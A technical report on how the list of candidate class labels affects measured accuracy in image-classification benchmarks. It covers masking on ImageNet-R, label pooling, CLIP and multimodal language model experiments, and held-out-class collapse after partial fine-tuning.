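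Neither label space is certain, but Mai and colleagues probably scored ImageNet-R against all 1,000 ImageNet classes, although they list only 200 for it. When they removed the 100 fine-tuning classes from the candidates, accuracy on pictures from the 100 held-out classes rose only from 24.2% to 24.6% for ResNet-50 and from 24.4% to 24.9% for ViT-B/32. Shrinking the list from 200 to 100 would be expected to bring a gain closer to the 5 or 6 points on the sketches. Half a point makes more sense if the list shrank from 1,000 to 900. The 36.2% was likely scored on only 200 classes, because the ImageNet-A paper, by an overlapping group of researchers, kept 200 of 1,000 logits.

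The two figures also come from different sets of images, as Mai and colleagues tested on 5,924 pictures, a fifth of ImageNet-R. Random sampling would move an accuracy of 24% by only about a point, far too little to explain the difference, though a different mix of classes could move it further. Differences in weights are a bigger concern, because networks with the ResNet-50 architecture can differ in accuracy by several points depending on their training. The 12-point gap is therefore only a plausible estimate. A single run with one set of weights on the dataset could measure it.

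### Recent tables for test-time adaptation

Results for newer models often leave the label space unclear. Many recent results on ImageNet-R come from test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to unlabelled test images as they arrive. In *DOME*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) raise a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 59.2% to 68.7%, equalling the best earlier method in their comparison. Their results table labels these figures top-1 accuracy but does not specify which classes the model could choose from. In the same table, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rises from 44.9% to 53.9%. These figures are unambiguous because ImageNet-Sketch includes every ImageNet class. The paper's average across the two datasets, 61.3% after adaptation, may therefore combine a masked score with one that masking would not change.

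The choice of candidate classes hardly matters within one table if every method is scored on the same candidates, but it can matter more than the method when comparing results across tables. The adaptation gains 9.5 points on ImageNet-R, while masking alone may add 12 points for ResNet-50. Taking the starting accuracy from one paper and the adapted accuracy from another could therefore create or erase an improvement of that size.

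Rusak and colleagues compared their adapted ResNet-50's error of 54.1% on ImageNet-R with the published 63.8%. They give the chance level on ImageNet-A as 0.1%, which implies 1,000 candidate classes. If they also scored ImageNet-R on 1,000 classes while the published figure was masked to the classes present, their method gained more than the 9.7 points they report. If both figures are masked, the 9.7-point gain stands.

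Masking before adaptation, unlike masking afterwards, changes the model's weights, as retraining does, so it can lower accuracy as well as raise it. Xu and colleagues' method rewards the model for spreading its predictions over many classes when averaged across a batch. If the 800 absent classes are included, that reward encourages some answers that cannot be right.

A single accuracy for ImageNet-R also averages over very different pictures. Before adaptation, the transformer of Xu and colleagues correctly classifies 75.3% of paintings but 37.3% of tattoos. The gap between the two ways of scoring can widen under a moderate shift and narrow under a severe one, so it may differ between these styles. The results are also harder to interpret because the part of the system that recognises domains was trained on images from five of the styles, including paintings and tattoos, although without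 class labels.

ImageNet-R may not be a new domain for models trained on large collections of web images. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) report that pre-training on Instagram pictures cut the ImageNet-R error of ResNeXt-101, a larger convolutional network, from 57.5% to 24.2%. ImageNet's collectors had excluded artistic renditions, but Instagram has many of them. Without examining the training images, the researchers could not tell whether the network had learned to cope with a shift or had seen such pictures before. Either explanation could shrink the masking gap, because the true class gets a higher score in both cases.

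### Labels that do not match one to one

Each class in the test sets discussed so far corresponds to one ImageNet class, but other datasets use broader labels. DomainNet, a collection of images in styles such as clipart, paintings and sketches, has a class "dog", while ImageNet has separate classes for breeds. Rusak and colleagues map DomainNet's classes to ImageNet's to create a test set called ImageNet-D, in which "dog" covers 132 ImageNet classes and "bird" covers 39.

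The mapping changes how hard the test is. A classifier that picks one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random answers "dog" 13.2% of the time and "bird" 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a label that matches only one ImageNet class. Confusing two breeds of terrier also no longer counts as an error. Accuracy after mapping is therefore not comparable with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, even on the same pictures.

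The tester also needs a rule for combining the scores of the subclasses, which is called pooling. The rule can take the highest probability among them, add them up, or average them. Suppose a classifier spreads its probability over a drawing as follows (the numbers are invented, and all subclasses not listed get zero):

| Label | Subclasses | Probabilities | Maximum | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
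| dog | 132 | 0.20, 0.18, 0.15 | 0.20 | **0.53** | 0.004 |
| bird | 39 | 0.30, 0.02 | **0.30** | 0.32 | 0.008 |
| teapot | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | **0.15** |

The maximum gives "bird", the sum gives "dog" and the average gives "teapot". Taking the maximum means finding the classifier's top class and using the broader label it belongs to. This ignores that the classifier is fairly sure it sees a dog and is unsure only of the breed. Summing is correct in probability theory when the subclasses exclude one another, because the probability of "dog" is then the sum of the probabilities of its breeds. But the result depends on the small probabilities being right. If each of the 132 breeds received 0.3% on every unfamiliar drawing, "dog" would start with about 40% whatever the drawing showed. Averaging has the opposite bias, against broad labels.

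Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, had to make this choice when their test classes were broader than the model's. Earlier work had used the maximum, but averaging did slightly better on their datasets and hierarchy, so they adopted it. The table shows how this result could reverse where some labels cover a hundred subclasses and others only one.

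Even with pooling, the tester may have to decide whether to mask, because some ImageNet classes may belong to none of the broader labels. The tester can mask these classes by removing them, or leave them as possible wrong answers. Two papers that use the same pictures, mapping and pooling rule can report different accuracies if they treat these classes differently.

CLIP can avoid pooling because it classifies images using class names. OpenAI's researchers first tested it with ImageNet's names, pooling where necessary, and then made a separate classifier for each dataset from that dataset's own names. On average, this raised effective robustness (accuracy on shifted images beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts) by 5 points. On ObjectNet the gain was 2.3 points, even though the 113 classes used were chosen for their overlap with ImageNet. These gains are not masking gaps, because changing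 the names also changes CLIP's scores.

### Correct answers among the absent classes

The masking gap counts every answer from an absent class as an error, but such an answer can correctly describe something in the image. Suppose a drawing labeled "lighthouse" also shows a water tower, and "water tower" is an absent class. If the classifier answers "water tower" without the mask and "lighthouse" with it, the image adds to the gap even though both objects are in the drawing.

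A 2026 reannotation of ImageNet shows how common such pictures are in the source data. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues had annotators list every ImageNet class they could see in 31,250 validation images from 625 classes. The annotators found several valid labels for 37.9% of the images, exactly one for 57.8%, and none for 4.3%. For 13.8% of the images, the original label was not among the new ones, either because another label was right or because none was.

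The new labels change the accuracies of models by very different amounts. Kisel and colleagues also report the share of images that each model gets right under both sets of labels, from which the last two columns follow by subtraction:

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Right only under new labels | Right only under original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1% | 47.9% | 12.2% | 1.3% |
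| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 84.1% | 87.1% | 7.5% | 4.5% |
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% | 5.7% | 5.8% |

PaliGemma 2 and GPT-4o are language models that also accept images, SigLIP 2 works much like CLIP, and EVA-02 is a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. Part of the improvement is automatic, because Kisel and colleagues count any answer as correct for the 4.3% of images without a valid label. Even after subtracting all of those, GPT-4o's answer matched a valid label but was scored as wrong under the original labels on at least 5.3% of images.

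These are false errors in the full 1,000-class test. Fewer of them would contribute to a masking gap, because the second object has to belong to an absent class and the classifier has to prefer that class to the labelled one. The 37.9% figure cannot be assumed to hold for ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R, whose pictures come from other sources. The students who checked ImageNet-A's images memorised the classes so that they could exclude pictures showing more than one of several hundred classes. Overlapping class names can cause false errors even when a picture shows only one object. Kisel and colleagues treat "notebook computer" and "laptop" as the same answer, but if a test set includes only one of them, the other becomes an absent class, and masking it "corrects" answers that were already right.

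The reannotation has its own biases. The annotators saw a model's top 20 predictions while they worked, which helped them remember the classes but may have nudged them towards labels that models tend to predict. Kisel and colleagues also left out most wild animals that only an expert can tell apart. In a second round, annotators reviewed images where GPT-4o's answer differed from the new labels, and they adopted or added that answer in about half of the cases, so even these careful labels were incomplete.

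Label errors can also distort the source baseline, as EVA-02 illustrates. Its accuracy barely changes, but only because the effects of two groups of images nearly cancel out. On 5.8% of the images, it gives the original label even though the annotators rejected it, perhaps because it learned the same labelling habits from ImageNet's training set. Those answers raise its accuracy on clean photographs, but would not do so on a new test set labelled differently. Some of the drop from source to target may therefore come from the labels rather than the pictures.

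A tester can estimate the false errors in a masking gap without relabelling the whole dataset, because only the images that the mask corrects matter. A person can check a random sample of these images to see whether the unmasked answer names something in the picture. If 100 images account for a gap of 10 points and the unmasked answer was valid for 20 of them, the absent classes actually lowered accuracy by 8 points.

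## Experiments that change the list of candidate labels

The most direct way to measure the effect of the candidate list is to test one model on the same images and change only the list. Researchers have done this with CLIP and, more recently, with language models that accept images. These experiments use ordinary benchmark photographs and do not vary the domain, so they measure how much surplus classes reduce accuracy without a shift, but not whether a shift makes the reduction larger.

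### How CLIP matches an image to class names

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training on pictures and captions from the web moves the vectors of matching pairs together and those of other pairs apart. To classify a photograph, a tester writes a short description of each candidate, such as "a photo of a lighthouse". CLIP compares the image's vector with the vector of each description and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

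$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{c \in B}\; \cos\big(f_I(x),\, f_T(t_c)\big)$$

Here $f_I$ is the image network, $f_T$ the text network, $t_c$ the description of class c and B the list of candidates.

The similarities serve as logits. Each depends only on the image and one description, so adding "water tower" to the list leaves the similarity for "lighthouse" unchanged. CLIP is therefore a fixed scorer, and adding names that match no test image can never raise its accuracy. A tester can add a candidate by writing one more description, without retraining the model.

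### Twenty groups of five classes

Ren and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that its creators sorted into 20 groups of five. The flower group, for example, consists of orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips.

Acc-C is the accuracy when the only candidates are the five names in an image's own group, averaged over the groups. This report writes it as Acc(A/A), where A is a group of five. For Acc-S, or stability, Ren and colleagues keep the images the same and add the names of the other 19 groups to the list, one group at a time. They compute the accuracy after each addition and average it over the 19 steps, 100 random orders, and then the 20 groups. For Acc-E, or extensibility, they add each new group's images along with its names and average the accuracy over all 20 stages, from five classes to 100.

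| Image network in CLIP | Acc-C | Acc-S | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN101 (a 101-layer ResNet) | 68.3% | 54.9% | 13.4 points |
| ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer) | 78.0% | 68.9% | 9.1 points |
| ViT-B/16 (the same, with smaller image patches) | 79.7% | 72.0% | 7.7 points |

These differences understate the full masking gap. Acc-S gives a list of 10 names as much weight as the full list of 100, and adding names cannot raise accuracy, so accuracy with all 100 names cannot exceed Acc-S. For one group, insects, the researchers also report accuracy with the full list. ViT-B/32 classifies 81.2% of the insects correctly with five candidates and 57.0% when the other 19 groups are added, a gap of 24.2 points.

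Acc-E looks like a separate result but contains almost the same information. When i groups are in play, each image competes against the names of its own group and of i − 1 others, whether or not the test includes pictures of those others. With groups of equal size, it follows that:

$$\text{Acc-E} = \frac{\text{Acc-C} + 19 \times \text{Acc-S}}{20}$$

For RN101 this gives 55.6%. Ren and colleagues measured 55.4%, and their random sampling of orders can explain the difference. The 12.9-point fall in extensibility and the 13.4-point fall in stability are therefore the same loss, calculated in slightly different ways.

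The average also hides large differences between groups. With ViT-B/32, Acc-S is only 0.53 points below Acc-C for flowers but 21.08 points below it for medium-sized mammals, although both groups get the same number of extra names. Ren and colleagues point to properties of the categories and to variation in how people name things. Judging from the lists, a simpler reason may be that other groups contain animals similar to the medium-sized mammals but no flowers. The medium-sized mammals are fox, porcupine, possum, raccoon and skunk, and other groups include wolves, squirrels and shrews.

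Results on larger lists also show that the similarity of the labels matters more than their number. Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13 broad groups of 20 ImageNet classes, such as birds, garments and furniture. RN101's accuracy fell by only 3.1 points, although the full list had 260 names. When they then merged separate datasets of flowers, pets and cars, its accuracy fell by 0.1 points, even though the cars alone add 196 names. When they merged CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it fell by 28.2 points, from 62.4% to 34.2%.

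Part of that last loss comes from scoring. The researchers removed exact duplicates from the merged list, but it still contained both "cat" from CIFAR-10 and "tiger cat" from ImageNet. If CLIP labels a CIFAR-10 picture of a tabby "tiger cat", the prediction counts as an error.

### Adversarial names and small margins

Ren and colleagues searched the nouns in WordNet, a large dictionary database, for the three that lower accuracy most when added to the candidate labels. For CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include horses and automobiles, they found "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae". Adding these three lowered accuracy by 52.7 points.

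Ren and colleagues conclude that CLIP is vulnerable to malicious vocabularies and represents abstract words poorly. The second conclusion is less certain, because some of these answers are defensible. Equidae is the horse family, so the name fits every horse in the test, and "bitmap" fairly describes a tiny digital picture. The search also used the test labels to find the most harmful words, so the result is a worst case that an ordinary list of classes is unlikely to reproduce. It still shows that a short list of extra names can reduce accuracy more than a long one.

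They attribute the losses to CLIP's small margins. The average similarity between an image and a description is 0.20, and it reaches only 0.26 when the description is correct. The median margin is 0.005, so for half of the images the true name either trails a rival or leads by less than 0.005. A new name therefore needs only a slightly higher similarity than the old rivals to change a correct answer.

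Ren and colleagues trace the small margins to text vectors that lie too close together, but two of their results suggest that this is only part of the cause. SLIP, a variant of CLIP trained on less data, has much more widely spread text vectors. Yet with the same ViT-B/16 architecture, it loses 13.5 points on CIFAR-100, while CLIP loses 7.7. They also enriched each description with captions of similar pictures, such as "Wooden bridge over a mountain river" for the class "bridge". This doubled the median margin of ViT-B/32 to 0.01, but the difference between Acc-C and Acc-S shrank only from 9.1 to 7.9 points.

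### Language models with the list in the prompt

A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, produces words instead of a score for each class. A tester therefore has to decide how to present the candidate labels and how to turn the reply into a label. Kisel and colleagues compared the common ways of doing this on the ImageNet photographs they had relabelled.

In the full-list test, the prompt contains all 1,000 class names and an instruction to answer with one of them. Some replies are not on the list, and the basic version of the test counts these stray answers as errors. A second version maps each stray answer to the nearest class name, using a text network that places phrases with similar meanings close together. In the free-answer test, the prompt contains no list. The model names the main object in its own words, and the same text network maps every reply to one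 of the 1,000 names. Accuracies against ImageNet's original labels were:

| Model | Full list | Full list, stray answers mapped | Free answer, mapped | Stray answers with the full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% | 5.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% | 10.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% | 26.8% |

The protocol changes LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by almost 19 points. Mapping recovers about a third of its stray answers (those that match no listed name) and about a fifth of GPT-4o's. About 35% of GPT-4o's stray answers and 36% of LLaVA-OneVision's consist of words from a listed name. GPT-4o declined to answer in 6% of its stray cases.

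The last two accuracy columns give the most informative comparison, because every reply in both ends up as one of the same 1,000 names. Including the list in the prompt raises GPT-4o's accuracy by 5.5 points and lowers LLaVA-OneVision's by 9.3. The prompts also differ in that the free-answer prompt asks for the most specific label possible. But if the list only supplied candidates, one would not expect it to help one model and hurt another.

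Free-answer accuracy also depends on the text network. GPT-4o's accuracy ranges from 63.9% to 70.9% across the networks and description templates that Kisel and colleagues tried. They chose the best network for each model by its accuracy on this same test, so the free-answer figures are somewhat inflated.

Absent classes have some effect on all three accuracies. The photographs come from 625 ImageNet classes, so 375 of the 1,000 names match none of the original labels. Kisel and colleagues did not repeat the tests with only the 625 names, which would have shown how much the other 375 lowered accuracy. The effect may be small, since most of the 375 are wild animals and the photographs mostly show other things.

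### Why a longer prompt differs from a longer list of candidates

For a fixed scorer, the list B determines which scores compete. For a language model, B is part of the input:

$$\text{fixed scorer: } \arg\max_{c \in B} o_c(x) \qquad\qquad \text{prompted model: } \arg\max_{s} P(s \mid x, B)$$

In the second expression, s can be any text. The formula is a simplification, because the model generates its reply one word or word fragment at a time. The probability of each one depends on the whole prompt, so the inequality for fixed scores no longer applies. The model can also produce a name that is not in the prompt.

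Even the order of the names can matter. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, tested two older models on Caltech101, a set of photographs in 101 classes:

| Model | No list | List in the dataset's order | List in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 47.1% | 70.5% | 62.1% |
| BLIP-2 (2.7B) | 46.9% | 53.8% | 22.3% |

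Shuffling the names would change nothing for CLIP. It cost BLIP-2 31.5 points, and left it less accurate than with no list at all.

The format of the answer has a similar effect. When Kisel and colleagues kept the same candidates but asked for a class number instead of a name, accuracy on a sample of 625 images fell from 42.6% to 7.7% for LLaVA-OneVision and from 74.2% to 70.2% for GPT-4o.

A model's answer for one image can also depend on the other images in the same request. Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten images at a time. Its accuracy rose from 75.8% when classes were mixed at random to 86.0% when all ten images came from one class, because the model tended to repeat a label within a batch. This tendency could distort a test on target data with few classes. If only five classes are present, a random batch of ten contains two images of each on average, so repeated labels are more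 likely to be right than in a batch drawn from 1,000 classes.

A tester can make a language model work as a fixed scorer by computing the probability of each class name separately, with a prompt that contains no list. When Zhang and colleagues did this for LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet, its accuracy rose from 22.8% with free answers to 35.3%. It reached 47.6% when they also adjusted for how probable each name is without the image. With 1,000 classes, Kisel and colleagues estimate that this method takes 1,000 times as much computation as generating one answer.

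The mapping step in the free-answer test is a fixed scorer that takes less work to run. If the model replies "striped stone tower by the sea", the similarity between that phrase and "lighthouse" does not depend on which other names are on the list. A tester can save the replies, map them once to all 1,000 names and once to only the classes present, and get a masking gap to which the inequality applies. This gap depends on both the model and the text network, and it may differ from the effect of shortening the list in a prompt.

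### What four-option tests overstate

Many benchmarks avoid long prompts by offering the correct name and three wrong ones. Kisel and colleagues measured how much this matters on 625 photographs, one per class. They chose the wrong options at random, by similarity of name, or from the classes that the classifier EVA-02 most often confuses with the correct one. The last column gives the basic full-list test on the same photographs:

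| Model | Four options, random | Four options, similar names | Four options, often confused | All 1,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 74.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6% | 92.7% | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3% | 88.6% | 79.9% | 42.6% |

Kisel and colleagues summarise the drop in accuracy when often-confused options replace random ones as 10 to 15%, but the table shows a wider range, from 9.0 points for GPT-4o to 19.4 for LLaVA-OneVision. Options with similar names are weaker distractors because objects with similar names can look different. For example, the names closest to "lens cap" are "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap".

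Random options make the models look almost equally good. GPT-4o and LLaVA-OneVision are 0.3 points apart with four random options and 32 points apart with the full list. Slavutsky and Benjamini's formula shows why such a ceiling is expected even for a fixed scorer. If the true class beats a random rival 99.9% of the time, it beats three rivals 99.7% of the time but 999 rivals only 36.8% of the time. Models with near-perfect scores on four options can therefore differ widely in accuracy on 1,000.

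The fall in accuracy from four options to 1,000 names differs from a masking gap because a mask applies one list to every image, whereas a four-option test builds a new list around each correct answer, which is impossible for unlabelled images. The model also picks a letter in the four-option test but writes out a name when given the full list. Stray answers account for part of the fall. LLaVA-OneVision gave 168 of them on these 625 images with the full list, whereas Kisel and colleagues observed none in the four-option tests.

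Giving a model only four options also lets it reach the expected answer by elimination. On 55 of the 625 photographs, the people who relabelled ImageNet rejected the original label in favour of others, but it still counted as correct in the test. GPT-4o chose the original label 99.6% of the time across the whole sample, because none of the three random alternatives fitted better.

Longer multiple-choice tests reduce these problems but do not remove them. In *Revisiting MLLMs*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) offered 26 options and gave CLIP-style models the same candidates. On ImageNet, Qwen2-VL scored 97.4% and SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, scored 97.7%. They concluded from such results that recent multimodal models can match CLIP-style ones. With all 1,000 names, Kisel and colleagues measured 82.4% for SigLIP and at most 68.7% for the newer Qwen3-VL. The two studies used different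 photographs and different Qwen models, but the near-tie at 26 options did not hold with the full list.

Zhang and colleagues had already seen the same pattern when they varied the number of candidate labels for each image. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 6 points below CLIP's with two candidates and 46 points below with 100. The error-rate ratios they report imply that CLIP's error rate rose from about 0.3% to 7%, and LLaVA-1.5's from about 6% to 53%.

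### Newer models and shifted images

Kisel and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on models from 2024 and 2025, but only with ordinary ImageNet photographs. They used GPT-4o instead of GPT-5 because they had technical problems accessing GPT-5, so their rates of stray answers may not hold for current systems. No published experiment appears to vary the candidate list on shifted images with models from 2025 or 2026.

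Tests on altered images usually use only one list of candidate labels. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout all 1,000 ImageNet class names for each of 6,874 images from the IllusionBench-IN test set, so its scores can't be used to tell how much accuracy depends on the list. Liu and colleagues kept the number of options at 26 when they moved from ImageNet to ObjectNet, and Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 86.9%. ObjectNet also has different classes, so this 10.5-point difference is not purely an effect of the domain.

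Some evidence suggests that a domain shift would change the effect of the list. In the full-list test of Kisel and colleagues, GPT-4o answered outside the list on 4.0% of images with exactly one valid label and on 16.4% of images with none. For LLaVA-OneVision, the rates were 24.1% and 42.5%. If a model also matches drawings less well to the listed names, more of its replies would fall outside the list, a source of error that a fixed scorer does not have. But an unusual picture of a familiar class still has a valid label, so the size of this effect on drawings is unknown.

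An experiment on shifted images would also have to keep the wording of the prompt constant. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that a poorly chosen prompt can lower a vision-language model's accuracy by 37%, which could hide the effect of the list or of the domain. A tester could use the same prompt throughout by collecting free answers once for photographs and once for drawings of the same 200 classes, saving them, and then mapping both sets to 200 and to 1,000 names. The four resulting accuracies would show whether the masking gap grows with the shift.

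## Experiments with models fine-tuned on only some classes

Fine-tuning a model on only some of its classes can widen the masking gap much more than changing the list of candidates did in the previous section's experiments. The model may almost stop predicting the remaining classes, even though it can still tell them apart. This is the clearest case of a severe drop in unmasked accuracy with a known cause, because researchers tested the parts of such models separately and then recovered much of the loss by adding a constant to some of the logits.

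### Zero-shot classifiers and their training classes

The same problem had already appeared in zero-shot learning, where a model relies on descriptions, such as lists of attributes, to recognise classes missing from its training images. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, let the models answer with the "seen" classes from training as well as the "unseen" ones, a setting known as generalized zero-shot learning. They used AwA, with 40 seen and 10 unseen kinds of animal, and CUB, with 150 seen and 50 unseen bird species. Three of their methods had these accuracies on images of unseen classes:

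| Method | AwA, unseen classes as candidates | AwA, all classes | CUB, unseen classes as candidates | CUB, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 51.1% | 2.4% | 38.8% | 4.0% |
| ConSE | 63.7% | 9.5% | 35.8% | 1.8% |
| SynC | 73.4% | 0.4% | 54.4% | 13.2% |

DAP predicts an image's attributes and infers its class from them. ConSE uses a classifier's probabilities for the seen classes to place an image in a space of word vectors. SynC builds a classifier for each unseen class from a shared set of base classifiers.

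None of these images belong to a seen class, so the difference between the two accuracies on each dataset is a masking gap. For SynC on AwA, the gap is 73 points. Of the three methods, SynC has the highest masked accuracy on AwA and the lowest unmasked accuracy. By contrast, adding the unseen classes to the candidates lowered accuracy on images of seen classes by at most 1 point.

Chao and colleagues attribute the imbalance to training. The training data included no images of unseen classes as negative examples, so the classifiers for seen classes did not learn to give such images low scores.

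### Calibrated stacking and AUSUC

Their remedy, calibrated stacking, subtracts a constant γ from the score of every seen class before picking the highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c \in Y}\; f_c(x) - \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[c \in S]$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the score of class c and S is the set of seen classes. When γ is zero, this is ordinary unmasked prediction. As γ grows, the classifier picks unseen classes more often, until it never picks a seen class, which is the same as masking the seen classes. A large negative γ masks the unseen classes instead.

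Each value of γ gives one accuracy on images of seen classes and another on images of unseen classes. Plotting these against each other for all values of γ produces the seen-unseen accuracy curve. The area under this curve (AUSUC) summarises it in one number between 0 and 1.

Neither accuracy can exceed the masked accuracy of its own group, so the area cannot exceed the product of the two masked accuracies. For SynC on AwA, these are 81.0% and 73.4%, so the ceiling is 0.59. Chao and colleagues measured an AUSUC of 0.58, but they had retuned the method for this measure, so the comparison is approximate. An area this close to the ceiling means some value of γ preserves most of the masked accuracy on both groups at once. The 0.4% accuracy therefore came mainly from an offset between the two groups of scores.

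Computing AUSUC requires labelled images of both groups. AUSUC describes the trade-offs that a model allows, but it does not show how a user without such images would choose γ.

### Holistic transfer

*Holistic Transfer* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied how to adapt a pre-trained model to a new domain when the user has labelled images from that domain for only some of the classes, but wants the model to recognise all of them there. A newly installed camera trap, for example, may photograph only a few of the local species in its first month. Unlike in zero-shot learning, the model has already learned the missing classes from images in pre-training. The user lacks the source data, however, and so cannot mix old images of those classes into the fine-tuning.

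Tu and colleagues fine-tuned on 30 of the 65 classes in Office-Home and averaged the results over six pairs of domains. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the 35 held-out classes from 65.7% to 22.4%, and accuracy on all 65 classes from 63.9% to 53.5%.

They also built a deliberately extreme test from six pairs of look-alike fungi, each with one toxic and one harmless species. After they fine-tuned CLIP on only the harmless species, it labelled 96.7% of the toxic fungi as harmless, up from 46.7%. The test had only 60 pictures, but mistaking toxic fungi for harmless ones shows why held-out classes can matter more than their number suggests.

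High accuracy on the fine-tuned classes (those in the fine-tuning data) can also mislead. On iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photographs, Tu and colleagues scored images of these classes both with and without the held-out classes as candidates:

| | All candidates | Held-out classes masked |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.7% | 58.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 51.1% | 52.7% |

Unmasked accuracy rose by 15 points while masked accuracy fell by 6. The model became worse at telling the fine-tuned species apart, but it now seldom confused them with held-out species. Fine-tuning had much the same effect as masking the held-out species, and a tester who saw only the unmasked accuracy could mistake this for better recognition.

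Tu and colleagues treated the drop in accuracy on held-out classes as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what a network learned before. Their method leaves out a few of the fine-tuning classes at a time, updates a copy of the model on each reduced set, and averages the updates. This should partly cancel biases towards particular classes while keeping the adaptation to the new style, which all the copies share. Combined with a frozen last layer and two penalties that preserve relationships between classes, the method brought held-out accuracy on Office-Home back to 66.5% and overall accuracy to 72.0%.

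### Accuracy among the held-out classes

Mai and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Tu's, asked whether the models had forgotten the held-out classes at all. They repeated the Office-Home experiment and added two others. In one, they fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 on a random half of the classes in ImageNet-R and, separately, in ImageNet-Sketch. In the other, they fine-tuned CLIP on half of the classes in each of eight datasets from VTAB, a collection of varied recognition tasks. With all classes as candidates, average accuracies before and after fine-tuning were:

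| Benchmark | Fine-tuned classes | Held-out classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R and Sketch | 23.5% → 81.3% | 23.8% → 3.5% | 23.6% → 43.3% |
| VTAB | 59.3% → 86.4% | 57.4% → 39.1% | 58.3% → 62.8% |
| Office-Home | 61.8% → 88.3% | 65.5% → 22.4% | 63.8% → 53.5% |

On the first two benchmarks the total rose, so overall accuracy alone would have hidden the collapse.

They then masked the fine-tuned classes, which are the absent classes for a test on held-out images alone. Averaging their detailed results gives:

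| Held-out images from | Held-out classes as candidates | All classes as candidates | Masking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 29.6% → 55.2% | 23.4% → 5.3% | 6 → 50 points |
| VTAB | 64.6% → 68.9% | 57.4% → 39.1% | 7 → 30 points |
| Office-Home | 71.5% → 73.7% | 65.5% → 22.4% | 6 → 51 points |

The images are the same before and after fine-tuning, so the domain cannot explain the change. On Office-Home, the models became 2 points better at telling the held-out classes apart, but the masking gap grew by 45 points, which accounts for the 43-point fall. Masked accuracy rose on average but fell on three of the eight VTAB datasets, by 3.1 points for textures, 2.7 for flowers and 0.5 for pets.

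### Better features, lower logits

A classifier of this kind has a feature extractor, which turns the image into a vector f(x), and a last layer, which multiplies that vector by one weight vector $w_c$ per class to produce the logits. To test the extractor alone, Mai and colleagues replaced the last layer with a nearest-class-mean classifier. They set aside labelled images of every class from the new domain, averaged the features of each class, and assigned each test image to the class whose average was closest to its own features.

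This test indicates that fine-tuning did not ruin the features of the held-out classes. Accuracy on held-out images, with all classes as candidates, rose from 32.5% to 50.5% on the two ImageNet sets and from 73.7% to 75.8% on Office-Home. It fell slightly on two of the six Office-Home pairs and on three VTAB datasets, by at most 3.6 points, on flowers. The test is only a diagnosis, because a user in this setting has no labelled images of held-out classes to average.

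Mai and colleagues derive a preliminary explanation for the improvement from a simple two-layer linear network. In this network, each training step moves an image's features in a direction set by the training images most similar to it. If the new domain changes similar classes in similar ways, learning to recognise cartoon dogs could also improve the features of cartoon wolves.

With the features intact, the fault had to lie in the last layer or in how it fits the features. The standard training rule shows how it arises. For a training image x of class y, one step with learning rate η changes the weight vector of class c by

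$$\Delta w_c = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[c = y] - p_c(x)\big)\, f(x)$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the probability the model gives to class c. A held-out class is never the true class of a training image, so its change is always $-\eta\,p_c(x)\,f(x)$. Every image pushes the weights of all held-out classes in the same direction, away from its features, and only the size of the push differs.

Measurements by Mai and colleagues fit this account. The weights of held-out classes moved in very similar directions during fine-tuning. On held-out images from ImageNet-Sketch, the logits of the true class and the highest-scoring other held-out class fell together, and the difference between them persisted. The held-out classes therefore kept their order but fell below the fine-tuned classes as a group. Of the two factors into which the softmax probability was split earlier, only the group factor collapsed.

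Fine-tuning also lengthened the weight vectors of the fine-tuned classes, which raises their logits, but this explains little of the bias. When Mai and colleagues scaled all the vectors to the same length, held-out accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 29.8% on Office-Home and from 3.5% to 3.8% on the ImageNet sets.

### One constant for all held-out classes

If the held-out logits are too low by a similar amount, adding a constant to all of them should undo the damage. This is calibrated stacking again, since raising one group by γ has the same effect as lowering the other. Take these invented logits from a model fine-tuned on castles but not on lighthouses or water towers:

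| Class | Status | Drawing of a lighthouse | Drawing of a castle |
|---|---|---|---|
| castle | fine-tuned | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| lighthouse | held-out | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| water tower | held-out | 0.4 | 0.2 |

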